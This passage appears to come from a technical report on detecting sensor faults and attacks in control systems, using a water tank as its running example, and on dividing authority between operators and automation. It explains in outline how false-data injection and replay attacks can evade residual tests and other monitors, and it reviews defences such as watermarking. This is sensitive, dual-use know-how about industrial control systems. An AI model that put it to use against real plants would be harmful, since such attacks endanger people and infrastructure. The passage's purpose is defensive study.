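An attacker who knows the filter's prediction can remove the noise by sending a reading exactly half a standard deviation below that prediction every second. Both sums then stay at zero and the alarm never sounds. Each false reading pulls the estimate down by about 0.5 mm relative to the true level, and because integral action masks the error, the tank overflows after about 4,000 s. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analyse this kind of attack on a plant with a Kalman filter and a failure detector, where the attacker tries to destabilise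 the plant without setting off the detector.

A residual that never varies is suspicious, and a test of its scatter would detect this crude version of the attack, but the attacker could add artificial noise. The plain water balance is harder to get round because the false reading is never used to correct it. After 1,000 s it differs from the display by 50 cm, whereas a 1% error in the inlet meter explains only 5 cm. It therefore makes sense to run the uncorrected balance beside the filter and to restart it whenever somebody reads the glass tube. The balance offers no protection if the attacker also falsifies the flow meters to match, using the rule a = Hc described earlier.

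### Working out which instrument is wrong

The water balance uses three instruments, so a large residual doesn't show which of them is wrong. To help identify it, engineers calculate more residuals, each from a different set of instruments. In the example tank, a computer can calculate the inflow from the valve opening and the supply pressure, and the outflow from the pump's speed. Each possible cause then makes a different set of residuals large.

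| Cause | Water balance | Inflow meter against valve | Outflow meter against pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter drifting | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |
| Inflow meter wrong | Disturbed | Disturbed | Normal |
| Outflow meter wrong | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
| Inlet valve partly blocked | Normal | Disturbed | Normal |
| Tank leaking | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |

In this tank, a leak can disturb the same check as a drifting level transmitter and produce identical readings. If 0.01 cubic metres per second escapes through a crack, integral action replaces it, so the inflow meter shows 0.06, the outflow meter shows 0.05 and the display shows 2 m, just as they did with the drifting transmitter. If the tank is leaking, the water really is at 2 m and the controller is right to add more, but if the transmitter is drifting, the water is rising towards the rim and somebody needs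 to cut the inflow. Vyas and Mercangöz note of their chemical plant, whose equations include a term for leaks, that even a correct diagnosis doesn't automatically determine the right intervention. In this tank the calculation can't reach a diagnosis, but an operator can, by reading the glass tube or looking for water on the floor.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, model leaks, changes in demand and failures of pumps and sensors all as unknown quantities added to the plant's equations. They call an attack unidentifiable if a different attack on as many points or fewer could have produced the same readings. They prove that an unidentifiable attack on k points exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most 2k points exists.

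If the leak lowers the water by 1 mm a second while the transmitter drifts upwards at the same rate, the display stays at 2 m and both flow meters show 0.05. Every check in the table is normal, yet the tank empties in 2,000 s. Two faults would hardly ever cancel so exactly by chance, but a thief could arrange it. In one example, Pasqualetti and colleagues construct an attack that steals water from the reservoir of a simulated supply network and alters the measurements to hide the loss.

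They also compare monitors that examine each moment separately with monitors that use a model of how the plant changes over time. The first kind cannot detect any attack that alters only the plant. For the tank, a level of 1.5 m is as possible as a level of 2 m, so detecting the missing water requires the history of the flows. To deceive the second kind, an attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with the model the whole time, which is much harder. In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design filters to detect and identify attacks on both the plant and its measurements.

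### Testing the readings with a known signal

An attacker who replays old readings needs no model of the plant, because the recording is already consistent with the plant's physics. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares the method to intruders replaying old security camera footage. A residual test may detect the moment when the recording begins, if the recorded level differs from the present one. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that after this moment the usual test is useless if the mismatch between the filter and the recording dies away, as it does in a stable system. If the mismatch grows, the test eventually detects the replay.

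Mo and Sinopoli propose the watermark mentioned earlier, a small random change to the controller's commands that should show up in the readings. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) presents countermeasures for attacks on sensors in industrial control systems more generally.

In the example tank, the computer could randomly raise or lower the inflow every minute, with equal probability, by 0.005 cubic metres per second, a tenth of its normal value. After allowing for the controller's own corrections, the level should rise or fall by 3 cm during that minute. If two genuine readings each scatter by 1 cm, comparing them gives the wrong direction less than 2% of the time. A replayed recording does not respond to the random changes, so its direction is wrong half the time. An alarm that sounds when at least three of the last ten directions are wrong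 catches about 95% of replays within ten minutes. False alarms occur in about one in 1,900 ten-minute blocks, or once every 13 days.

The watermark makes control slightly worse because the level never settles. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the signal's size as a trade-off between this loss and the chance of detection. A few centimetres of movement don't matter in the tank, but operators at the air-separation plant at Nanjing, where a small measurement error led to an accident, would have good reason to object to deliberate disturbances.

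The check also has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach. The attacker would have controlled any watermark test running on the controllers that Stuxnet took over, but a separate computer with its own connection to the valve and the sensor might have detected that the two no longer matched.

A watermark doesn't expose the water thief, because the thief adds an error to the live reading and leaves the rest intact, including the tank's response to every coin toss. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that watermarks have this limit in all linear systems. The responses to the watermark and the attack add together, so an attack that was undetectable without the watermark remains undetectable with it, even if the attacker doesn't know the watermark. They conclude that a replay is not the worst attack a plant can face.

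In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue that passive monitoring can fail against an attacker who knows the plant's model and has access to enough of its signals, and they recommend active detection. Much of their apparent disagreement with Pasqualetti and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The proof by Pasqualetti and colleagues assumes one who knows the whole model and the state of the plant at all times. Few real attackers know that much, and a random signal is useful against those who don't.

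These attacks also work on real equipment. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* demonstrates a replay, a constant false offset and a hidden disturbance on a laboratory process with four water tanks, controlled over a wireless network.

### Recovering the true level

Even after a monitor has detected an attack, the controller still needs a level to act on. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out when a computer can recover the true state of a plant although some sensors are lying. In their model, the state x and the readings y follow

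x(t + 1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here A describes how the plant changes from one step to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. For an uncorrupted sensor e is zero, and for a corrupted one it can be anything. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, but the computer isn't told which ones.

Let z be the difference between two possible states. A sensor "sees" z if its entry is not zero in at least one of Cz, CAz, CA²z and so on, up to the last step observed. The computer can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors exactly when

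more than 2q sensors see z, for every z other than zero

If only 2q sensors could tell two states apart, the attacker could falsify half of them. Then q sensors would support one state and q the other, and the computer could not choose between them. With q = 0, the condition reduces to ordinary observability, which requires that for any two states, at least one sensor can tell them apart. Because there are only p sensors, q must be less than half of p.

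Three level transmitters on one tank all register any change in level, so they tolerate one corrupted reading, as the vote in the previous section did. Sensors that measure different things can also meet the condition if their readings are compared over time. For example, a pipe near the bottom might join two tanks, with one transmitter on the left tank and two on the right. At any single moment, only one transmitter measures the left-hand level, so the attacker can falsify that reading without being detected. But if the left tank were actually fuller, water would flow through the pipe and raise the right-hand level. After one more time step, all three transmitters would have registered the difference, so the system tolerates one corrupted sensor.

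Adding sensors does not always help. A tank with one level transmitter and four flow meters can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor, although the limit of fewer than half would allow two. The flow meters give the same readings whether the tank started at 2 m or 2.3 m, and only the transmitter's reading differs. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the upper limit, meaning that choosing the numbers in A and C at random would produce an exception with probability zero. Engineers don't choose those numbers at random, though, and an exception can be ordinary equipment, like this tank.

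Recovering the state in practice takes a further step. The ideal method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings. This quickly becomes impractical, since a plant with 20 sensors has about 432,000 possible sets of up to nine liars. Traditional fault detection, with one residual for each way the plant can fail, runs into the same problem. Fawzi and colleagues instead choose the state that makes the total size of the supposed errors as small as possible, which a computer can calculate efficiently. For three level readings of 2.00, 2.02 and 4.00 m, this means finding the level L that minimises

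|2.00 − L| + |2.02 − L| + |4.00 − L|

The answer is the median, 2.02 m. The calculation therefore generalises the three-way vote to sensors that measure different things at different times.

The easier method works only under a stricter condition. For any difference z, the combined response of any q sensors must be smaller than the combined response of all the others. If only 1% of the difference between the two joined tanks evens out in each step, the right-hand transmitters have barely responded after two steps. The calculation would accept a false reading from the left tank, because two tiny errors on the right add up to less than one large error on the left. The method needs a record long enough for the levels to even out, and the controller may act on the false value in the meantime.

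The basic equations also leave out ordinary measurement noise, which could hide so small a response for some time. Fawzi and colleagues show that a designer can sometimes make corrupted readings easier to handle by changing the control law. If a local controller has a secure connection to its sensors, the designer can choose its settings so that a remote monitor tolerates as many corrupted links as possible, while still choosing almost freely how fast the plant responds.

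### Detectors that learn the plant's habits

All these calculations need equations for the plant, and many plants are too complicated to describe well with equations. An alternative is to learn the normal relations between readings from records of past operation. Tarcsay, Bárkányi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, use principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that describe how healthy readings vary together. In the example tank, inflow and outflow normally rise and fall together. A statistic called Q measures how far a set of readings departs from the learned patterns, so an inflow of 0.07 with an outflow of 0.05 would give a high Q. A second statistic, T², measures how extreme the readings are within those patterns, so two flows of 0.09 would give a high T². Adding earlier readings to each sample lets the method learn how the plant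 changes over time.

Neural networks can learn less regular relations. Wu and colleagues used one for the cooling loop for experiment racks because friction, pulsation from the pump and other effects made the loop hard to describe with equations. They trained a small network, with five inputs and ten hidden units, to estimate the loop's normal output. The hidden units also received their own previous values, which gave the network a short memory. The residual was the difference between the network's estimate and the actual output.

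A learned detector can give false alarms when the plant enters a healthy condition that its training data did not include. If it predicts the next level mainly from the last few level readings, it can also follow a slow drift, as the Kalman filter does.

Researchers often test learned detectors on recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, and a common scoring rule called point adjustment overstates their performance. The rule credits a detector with every second of an attack if the detector raises an alarm during any one of those seconds. This is partly reasonable, because an operator needs only one alarm, but a long attack gives a detector many chances to be right by luck.

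The effect appears in a hypothetical 100,000 s recording that contains ten attacks of 1,000 s each. The "detector" ignores the sensors and raises an alarm in a randomly chosen 1% of seconds.

| | Each second scored separately | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds credited, out of 10,000 | 100 | Almost all |
| False alarms | 900 | 900 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 10% | 92% |
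| Recall (share of attack seconds found) | 1% | Almost 100% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall, best value 1) | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The detector scores 0.96 even though it uses no information about the plant and gives a false alarm about every 100 s. High scores under point adjustment are therefore weak evidence that a detector works unless the researchers also report how a random detector scores on the same recording. Point adjustment also doesn't account for delay. If the tank overflows after 1,000 s, an alarm at 990 s gets the same score as one at 10 s, although the operator could do almost nothing in the remaining 10 s.

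A more useful test would count each attack once and report how long the detector took to find it and how many false alarms the detector gave per day. Even then, a good result on recorded data may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector, as the recorded attackers didn't. Such an attacker could adjust the false readings to stay below the detector's threshold. Wolleswinkel, Ferrari and Mazo point out that stealthy attacks defeat classical anomaly detection by definition.

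### What to tell the operator

An alarm that reads only "anomaly detected" leaves the operator to repeat the whole calculation. A better message for the drifting tank would name the suspect reading and state that, over the last 100 s, the flow meters have shown 1 cubic metre more water entering than leaving, but the level display has not moved. It should also list a leak as the other possible explanation and suggest reading the glass tube, which would distinguish a leak from a false reading.

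The message should also indicate how confident the diagnosis is. Suppose that this kind of transmitter starts to drift once in five years and that a tank of this kind springs such a leak once in 50 years. If one of the two has happened, the odds are ten to one that the transmitter is at fault, a probability of 91%. However, with a threshold of 12, the cumulative-sum test gives about 60 false alarms a year, while drifts and leaks together cause one real alarm every four or five years. When the alarm first sounds, the chance that there is any fault is therefore less than half a percent.

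That chance changes quickly if the computer keeps counting. A real drift adds about 0.5 to the sum every second, so after another minute and a half the sum has passed 50, while a chance excursion has usually fallen back. The display could therefore start with a quiet note that it is checking the level transmitter, then give a firm warning as the evidence builds. A short wait does little harm when a tank has half an hour to spare, but pilots may not have time to wait.

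Tarcsay and colleagues focus more on the number of alarms. They point out that ordinary statistical monitoring raises the same alarm for a harmless disturbance as for a dangerous one. Their method combines the severity of a fault, its probability and how easily the monitor might miss it. It raises alarms only for conditions that call for a shutdown or other drastic action, and shows a milder warning for the rest. They also criticise earlier methods that calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a normal curve and the size of a deviation, because the significance of a deviation depends on the variable and the safeguards. The same objection applies to Wen's formula for the risk of conflict.

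The severity of a false level reading depends on what uses it. A warning is enough if the transmitter feeds only a monthly report, but if the controller is using the reading to move the inlet valve, the operator also needs to know that.

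## Who should have the last word when they disagree?

An operator who learns that the tank's level reading is suspect still has to decide what to do with the inlet valve. Much earlier, the designer has to decide whether the operator may override the controller and move that valve. Sometimes both decisions can be made without knowing which reading is right.

### Acting on a doubtful alarm

Suppose the water in the example tank passes 3.5 m in one hour out of every 1,000. A sensor detects 99% of these high levels and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours there are 100 high levels, and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

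An operator who says "that's probably false" is therefore correct. But if an overflow costs 100 times as much as a shutdown, ignoring 100 such alarms leads to nine overflows, which cost as much as 900 shutdowns. Obeying all of them costs 100. With p for the probability that the alarm is true, L for the cost of an overflow and C for the cost of a shutdown, the rule is to shut the inlet when

p × L > C

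In this case, the same valve action is right whenever the probability that the reading is correct is above 1%. A controller that treats the reading as certain and an operator who gives it a 5% chance of being right should therefore do the same thing with the valve, and their disagreement about the sensor can wait until afterwards.

If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also shows a high level, the probability that the level really is high rises to about 91%. If it shows a normal level, the probability falls to 0.1%, its value before either sensor gave a reading, and the inlet can stay open. Shutting down at every alarm means 1,098 shutdowns. Waiting for the second sensor to confirm means 108 shutdowns and about one overflow, which together cost as much as 207 shutdowns. A second transmitter gives its reading at once. If the second source is the glass tube, somebody has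 to read it within 250 s, because water rising at 2 mm a second takes that long to get from 3.5 m to the rim.

So far, a needless shutdown has counted as a small, fixed loss. Without a language model, the chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated had 18 shutdowns and a loss of $399,000, or roughly $22,000 per shutdown at the prices they assumed. A shutdown can also hurt people, because restarting the plant can cause an accident. If one restart in ten caused an accident as bad as an overflow, the expected loss from a shutdown would be 11 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 11%, and the 9% alarm would no longer justify shutting the inlet. That accident rate is much higher than any real plant would accept. But if the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, shutting the inlet on a false alarm would empty the tank from its normal level in 400 s, which may be as bad as the overflow.

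The same costs help to settle who should prevail. Let r be the share of disagreements in which the operator is right to keep the inlet open. Always following the controller costs rC per disagreement, and always following the operator costs (1 − r)L, so the operator should have the last word only if

r > L / (L + C)

If an overflow costs 100 times as much as a needless shutdown, the operator should have the last word only if they are right about 99% of the time when they disagree with the controller. If the two cost the same, 50% is enough, and if the shutdown costs ten times as much as the overflow, about 9% is enough. Engineers can't work out from accident records how often operators are right, but they usually have some idea of the costs, which differ enormously between a water tank and an aircraft whose software may push the nose down.

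### Priority for the operator

In his thesis, Wen argues that once somebody has confirmed a sensor fault, the operator's higher priority "should be unambiguous". The plant must be able to switch to manual control, and the operator needs a simple procedure for resolving the conflict. Wen accepts that automated systems are more reliable than people, but argues that these systems can't make value judgments or correct the consequences of their own failures. The remedies he lists, such as restoring power, correcting the wiring, flushing out dirt and recalibrating, are also mostly jobs a tank controller can't do.

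The rule is hard to dispute when a fault is confirmed, but during most of a disagreement nobody has confirmed anything. If the operator's conviction counts as confirmation, the rule also gives control to an operator who is wrong, as the operators at Three Mile Island were when they cut back the emergency water. If confirmation requires an independent test, the rule leaves open who has control until the result arrives, which took 55 minutes on the Lufthansa flight with the frozen sensors.

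Giving the operator priority also removes less danger than Wen's terms suggest. Under his definition, an action conflict can occur only if the controller has at least equal priority, so a plant that always lets the operator override the controller has no action conflicts, even though its tanks can still overflow. Writing later about AI more generally, Wen holds that AI should not have higher priority than the human at present, but concedes that AI then cannot resist a person who wants to do damage.

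### A limit that neither can cross

Béla Lipták, an automation consultant who edits a standard handbook for instrument engineers, wants to take some decisions away from both the operator and the automated controller. He calls his proposal "overrule safety control" in *What Is the Proper Role of Automation?*, a column of letters and replies in the trade magazine Control. The proposal resembles the mechanism that keeps a moving train's doors shut, whether a driver or an autopilot is driving. Lipták says he studied seven major accidents and blames five of them on manual operation without such a limit.

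He also says that if the protection itself fails, the operator and the autopilot carry on as if it had never existed, so nobody is worse off than before. This is true only if the protection fails by doing nothing. It can also fail by acting on a false reading, as MCAS did. At the example tank, a protective system with a dead sensor leaves the inlet as it was, but one whose sensor falsely shows 4 m shuts the inlet and keeps it shut, whatever the operator sees in the glass tube.

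Lipták's remedy is better sensors. In aircraft, he would replace pitot tubes, which ice can block, with redundant radar backed up by satellite navigation. These can measure speed over the ground, but whether an aircraft stalls depends on its motion through the air, and in a strong wind the two speeds can differ by 100 knots. A limit that nobody can override would then be based on the wrong speed.

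In *Reader Feedback*, Martel (2014) replied to Lipták, who had cited Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its pitot tubes iced over. Martel argues that the root cause of these and many other accidents was incorrect or inconsistent information reaching both the control system and the operator, so the remedy is better sensors, training and management. He adds that many plants and vehicles have no safe state to enter when something fails, and that digital control and safety systems have themselves failed unpredictably, with their outputs stuck on, stuck off or switching back and forth. He would not trust such a system to override an operator, and notes that trusting the machine also means trusting the person who programmed it.

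The two accidents support different sides. On Air France 447, the speed readings disagreed wildly, and a limit based on them could have made things worse. At Three Mile Island, Martel is right that the operators had misleading information, but a system that stopped them from cutting back the emergency water would probably have kept the core covered even without better information.

A limit like Lipták's is therefore suitable when the danger has a known safe response, such as shutting the inlet of an ordinary water tank, and several different instruments can measure the quantity being limited. Martel's argument is stronger when stopping is itself dangerous.

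### Authority that depends on the time left

Both of these positions decide in advance who has the last word. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers should also ask when each party should have it, because people tire and situations change. The idea goes back to a 1974 US Air Force project, in which researchers found that a pilot and a computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still conflict.

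Inagaki describes the ways to divide authority with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. The table applies five of the scale's levels to a high reading in the example tank. In the third column the reading is true but the operator is away, and in the fourth the reading is false and the operator knows it.

| Level | Response to a reading above 3.5 m | True reading, operator away | False reading, operator present |
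|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests shutting the inlet | The tank overflows | The operator ignores the suggestion |
| 5 | Shuts the inlet if the operator approves | The tank overflows | The operator refuses |
| 6 | Shuts the inlet after 60 s unless the operator vetoes it | The inlet shuts in time | The operator vetoes it |
| 7 | Shuts the inlet, then informs the operator | The inlet shuts in time | The operator has to reopen it |
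| 10 | Shuts the inlet and ignores the operator | The inlet shuts in time | The inlet stays shut |

Level 6 gives the right result in both columns, although the tank takes on an extra 12 cm of water during the one-minute veto period. It works because the tank has 250 s to spare. An aircraft on its take-off run at 140 knots covers 72 m every second, so a pilot who spends three seconds judging an engine warning uses more than 200 m of runway. A take-off therefore leaves too little time for a useful veto period.

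Aviation mostly stays low on the scale of automation, even when time is short. When the collision-avoidance system TCAS predicts that two aircraft will collide, it issues instructions to climb or descend, and the pilots have five seconds to begin. Some of these instructions are unnecessary, and pilots may disregard one if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki places TCAS at level 4 because it cannot move the controls.

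Inagaki questions whether automation should always stop there. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a terrain warning and applied full thrust at once, but they had forgotten that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. His argument is persuasive for Cali, but the engineers of the Learjet that overran its runway had presumably found it just as hard to imagine a pilot wanting reverse thrust in the air. In that accident the automatic correction killed people because damaged sensors wrongly indicated that the aircraft was in the air.

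Giving the automation the last word when time is short has a weakness, because the automation estimates the time left from its own readings. If the tank's reading jumps falsely from 2 m to 4 m, there appears to be no time left, and the automation takes over just when the operator should be in charge. An attacker could cause the jump on purpose. A designer can reduce the problem by requiring two different instruments to agree that time is short, or by making the automation ignore any rise that the inlet pipe could not have produced.

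Inagaki acknowledges that giving a computer authority conflicts with a common design principle, that the human must remain the final authority. He doesn't think verbal argument can settle the matter and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) regard automation that can take authority under time pressure as necessary for safety. They studied people's trust in it because it is not obvious that people accept it.

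### Asking a third person

Wen tentatively suggests another option, which is to refer the conflict immediately to a human outside the system in dispute. An outsider has no stake in having been right and may notice what an operator focused on the valve has missed.

An outsider with the same evidence can't do much, though. When the first officer of the second Lion Air flight asked air traffic control for his altitude, the controller could only repeat what the aircraft was transmitting. A supervisor looking at the tank's screen in another building sees the same 4 m as everyone else, but even a trainee standing beside the glass tube can settle the question by reading the level. The technicians who found the fault on the Lufthansa flight helped because they had time to study the values from all three sensors, while the pilots were busy keeping the aircraft level.

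Consulting somebody also takes time. If the tank will be full in 250 s and a supervisor needs five minutes to answer the phone and understand the problem, the water reaches the rim first. A plant that wants a third person to decide therefore needs a rule for how to set the valve in the meantime. For an ordinary water tank, that rule would be to shut the inlet.

### Dividing authority in practice

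Process plants already use something close to Lipták's limit. If the example tank has a safety instrumented system, the system shuts the inlet at 3.5 m regardless of what the operator or the controller commands. The operator can also shut the inlet earlier, so a disagreement between the operator and the safety system ends with the inlet shut. This works well when a shut inlet is safe, because nobody has to decide who is right until the tank is out of danger.

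The system does need a bypass, because technicians have to test and replace its sensors while the plant runs. IEC 61511 requires that a key or password guard the bypass, that the operator know when it is on, and that the plant limit how long it lasts and provide other protection in the meantime. At the tank, that protection could be a person watching the glass tube with a radio and a hand valve.

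The time limit on a bypass matters because a protective function bypassed for 88 hours a year is unavailable 1% of the time. Without substitute protection, that alone uses up all the unavailability allowed at safety integrity level 2, leaving no allowance for sensor failures.

An operator who is sure that a shutdown is false may find these rules maddening, because getting approval can take longer than the dispute. The delay is useful when the operator is mistaken, but it also gives people a reason to leave a bypass on once they have it. Even a limit that nobody can override while it is on gives no protection if someone has quietly turned it off beforehand. Control Design's *Automated Systems Can Stop Accidents in Nuclear Plants*, a report on a talk by Lipták, includes the complaint that backup cooling and safety devices are often switched off.

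Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, divides authority differently because an aircraft has no equivalent of a shut inlet. The software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, and if they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up, MCAS does not act. The 21° error on the Lion Air flights would have kept MCAS off throughout. If both sensors show a high angle, MCAS can push the nose down only once per event. It also can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

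The pilots therefore have the last word in both cases. MCAS switches off when its sensors disagree, and the pilots can overpower it when the sensors agree but are wrong. The second protection is needed because two sensors can freeze at nearly the same angle, as they did on the Airbus flights, and comparing them would not reveal the fault. The drawback is that a single bad sensor now disables MCAS when the pilots might need it. That is a reasonable trade-off for a function that matters only in rare manoeuvres, but it would be a poor one for a tank's only protection against overflowing.

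Vyas and Mercangöz apply the plant engineers' division to language models by giving them no control over the plant's 11 protective functions. The language model can therefore make a bad suggestion about a false reading, but it cannot prevent the shutdown that follows. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI in critical infrastructure generally, with narrow permissions, a way to undo actions, and human approval before important ones.

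Such a plant can shut down even when nobody has made a mistake. For four of the scenarios in which the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz searched the available single actions and found none that would have kept the plant running. If those were the only choices, it was right for the protective logic to have the last word, and a better language model could not have prevented the shutdown.

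Most of these arrangements settle a conflict by ranking one party above the other. Wen and Khan instead take the ways people resolve conflicts with one another and reinterpret them for AI. Their model quantifies the risk of a conflict and sets out strategies meant to minimize it. They apply the model to the kind of separator that Wen had simulated earlier, and they hope it will lead to AI systems that respond better to human input in real time. They say that nobody had systematically studied how to resolve conflicts between people and AI before.

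The idea is attractive because people who disagree don't just check who is senior; they also explain themselves, look again or give way on what matters less. But reducing the conflict is good only if it also makes the plant safer. In the example tank, if the operator gives in to a false reading of 2.5 m, the conflict ends but the water keeps falling. Wen's earlier test of whether D is shrinking has the same problem, because dirt in the glass tube can bring the two readings together just as a repair can. Any rule for resolving conflicts needs a separate check of the true water level.

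### Taking over by hand

Giving the operator the last word helps only if the operator can use it in time. Suppose an alarm tells the tank's operator to take over because the transmitter has stuck. The operator needs 60 s to notice the alarm and understand it, 120 s to read the glass tube and return, and 10 s to shut the valve, or 190 s in all. The latest level at which the automation can safely hand over is

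4 m − (rate of rise × time the operator needs)

When the water rises 2 mm a second, the alarm must sound by 3.62 m to leave the operator enough time, so an alarm at 3.5 m is early enough. If the inflow doubles to 0.1 cubic metres per second, the water rises 5 mm a second and the limit drops to 3.05 m. The same alarm is then too late, even if the operator responds just as quickly. It is also too late at the original rate if the operator is busy with something else and takes two minutes longer to respond.

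The person taking over needs to know the state of the system as well as the fact that control has changed hands. A controller that has been acting on a false reading leaves the valve in the wrong position, and an operator who assumes the position is roughly right will misjudge the state of the plant. On the second Lion Air flight, the captain passed the controls to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. In a review of automation for pilots, USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses that the crew must stay aware of the situation during a handover, and that the display should show what the automation is doing and what it is about to do.

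If integral action keeps adding up the false error while the operator runs the valve by hand, the valve jumps when the operator switches back to automatic control. Designers prevent this by making the controller's output follow the actual valve position during manual control.

People lose skills they don't use, and good automation gives them little occasion to use them. In the column in Control, Jake Brodsky, an engineer at a large water and sewer utility, describes what happened after his employer automated its filter backwash in the mid-1980s. (A backwash cleans a filter by sending water through it in reverse.) Operators who had needed to know the sequence of valves and pumps now just pushed a button, and the automation worked very reliably. Within a few years most of them had forgotten how a backwash worked. The plant superintendent, who still remembered, designed more and more elaborate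 versions to save water or energy. Then he retired, the controls engineer changed jobs, and the staff were left with an ageing system they were afraid to upgrade.

This is one person's recollection, but the pattern is familiar enough that regulators look for remedies. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined adaptive automation partly because researchers had proposed it to limit complacency, lost awareness and the decline of manual skills. If the automation sometimes returns a task to the operator during quiet periods, the operator gets practice. A simpler measure is to switch the automation off occasionally, with the protective system still on, and time how long staff take to stabilize the plant. If operators at the example tank take 300 s in a drill, a procedure that allows them 190 s doesn't give them enough time to use their authority.

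The argument for letting people overrule the controller rests on their judgment, but a controller that works well for years weakens that judgment. Brodsky concludes that plants still need people until the instruments become extremely reliable, but that people with little practice won't know what to do when the instruments fail. If both are true, a plant that wants its operators to have the last word has to keep paying for their practice.

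### Blame for following the only reading

An operator who has formal authority but no independent evidence can still be blamed. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines this at the dairy mentioned earlier, where a false alert can lead an operator to flush a full milk container instead of spending about 15 minutes climbing up to check it.

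A false alert occurs about once a month across 30 containers, while each container gives 4.8 true alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are true. The operators estimate that from memory alone they can tell whether a container is empty nine times out of ten. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 Israeli shekels on average, and a needless inspection costs 750 shekels in lost production.

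| Operator's own impression | Chance that the alert is false | Expected cost of flushing | Expected cost of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container is empty | 0.003% | 0.14 shekels | 750 shekels |
| The container still has milk | 0.22% | 11 shekels | 748 shekels |

An operator who doubts the alert should flush anyway. The earlier calculation applies with the consequences reversed, because here the action in doubt stops production for a check.

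Douer and colleagues then apply their Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu. With X for the operator's choice, Y for the sensor's signal and H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty,

responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X)

The result is 1 if the operator's choices are unrelated to the signal. It is 0 if the signal completely determines the choice, because no uncertainty about X remains once Y is known. This is the case for an operator who rightly always complies, and so passes the sensor's output on to the pump.

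Douer and colleagues described to five people at a dairy a busy morning on which an operator complied with a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the scenario had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker judged much the same. The supervisor said the operator could have called the shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour before. Five people in one dairy can't show how common these views are.

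The supervisor has a point that the formula does not capture, because the operator might have been able to do something despite the score of zero. The score describes the best policy given what the operator knows, and the operator in this dairy knew very little. Inspecting becomes worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds 13%. To raise that chance from 0.025% to 13%, an operator needs evidence that is about 600 times as likely when the alert is false as when it is true. A memory that is right nine times out of ten provides a factor of nine. The time of the last filling could provide much more, since a full container lasts about four hours and is very unlikely to be empty after 30 minutes.

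Calling the shift manager about every alert would not be sensible either. At 50 shekels for each minute of lost production, a call made only on a vague doubt would have to take less than 14 seconds to pay for itself. The dairy could instead show the time of the last filling next to each alert. An operator who saw "filled 30 minutes ago" beside "empty" would have a good reason to climb the ladder and check, and a manager could fairly complain if the operator flushed the container anyway.
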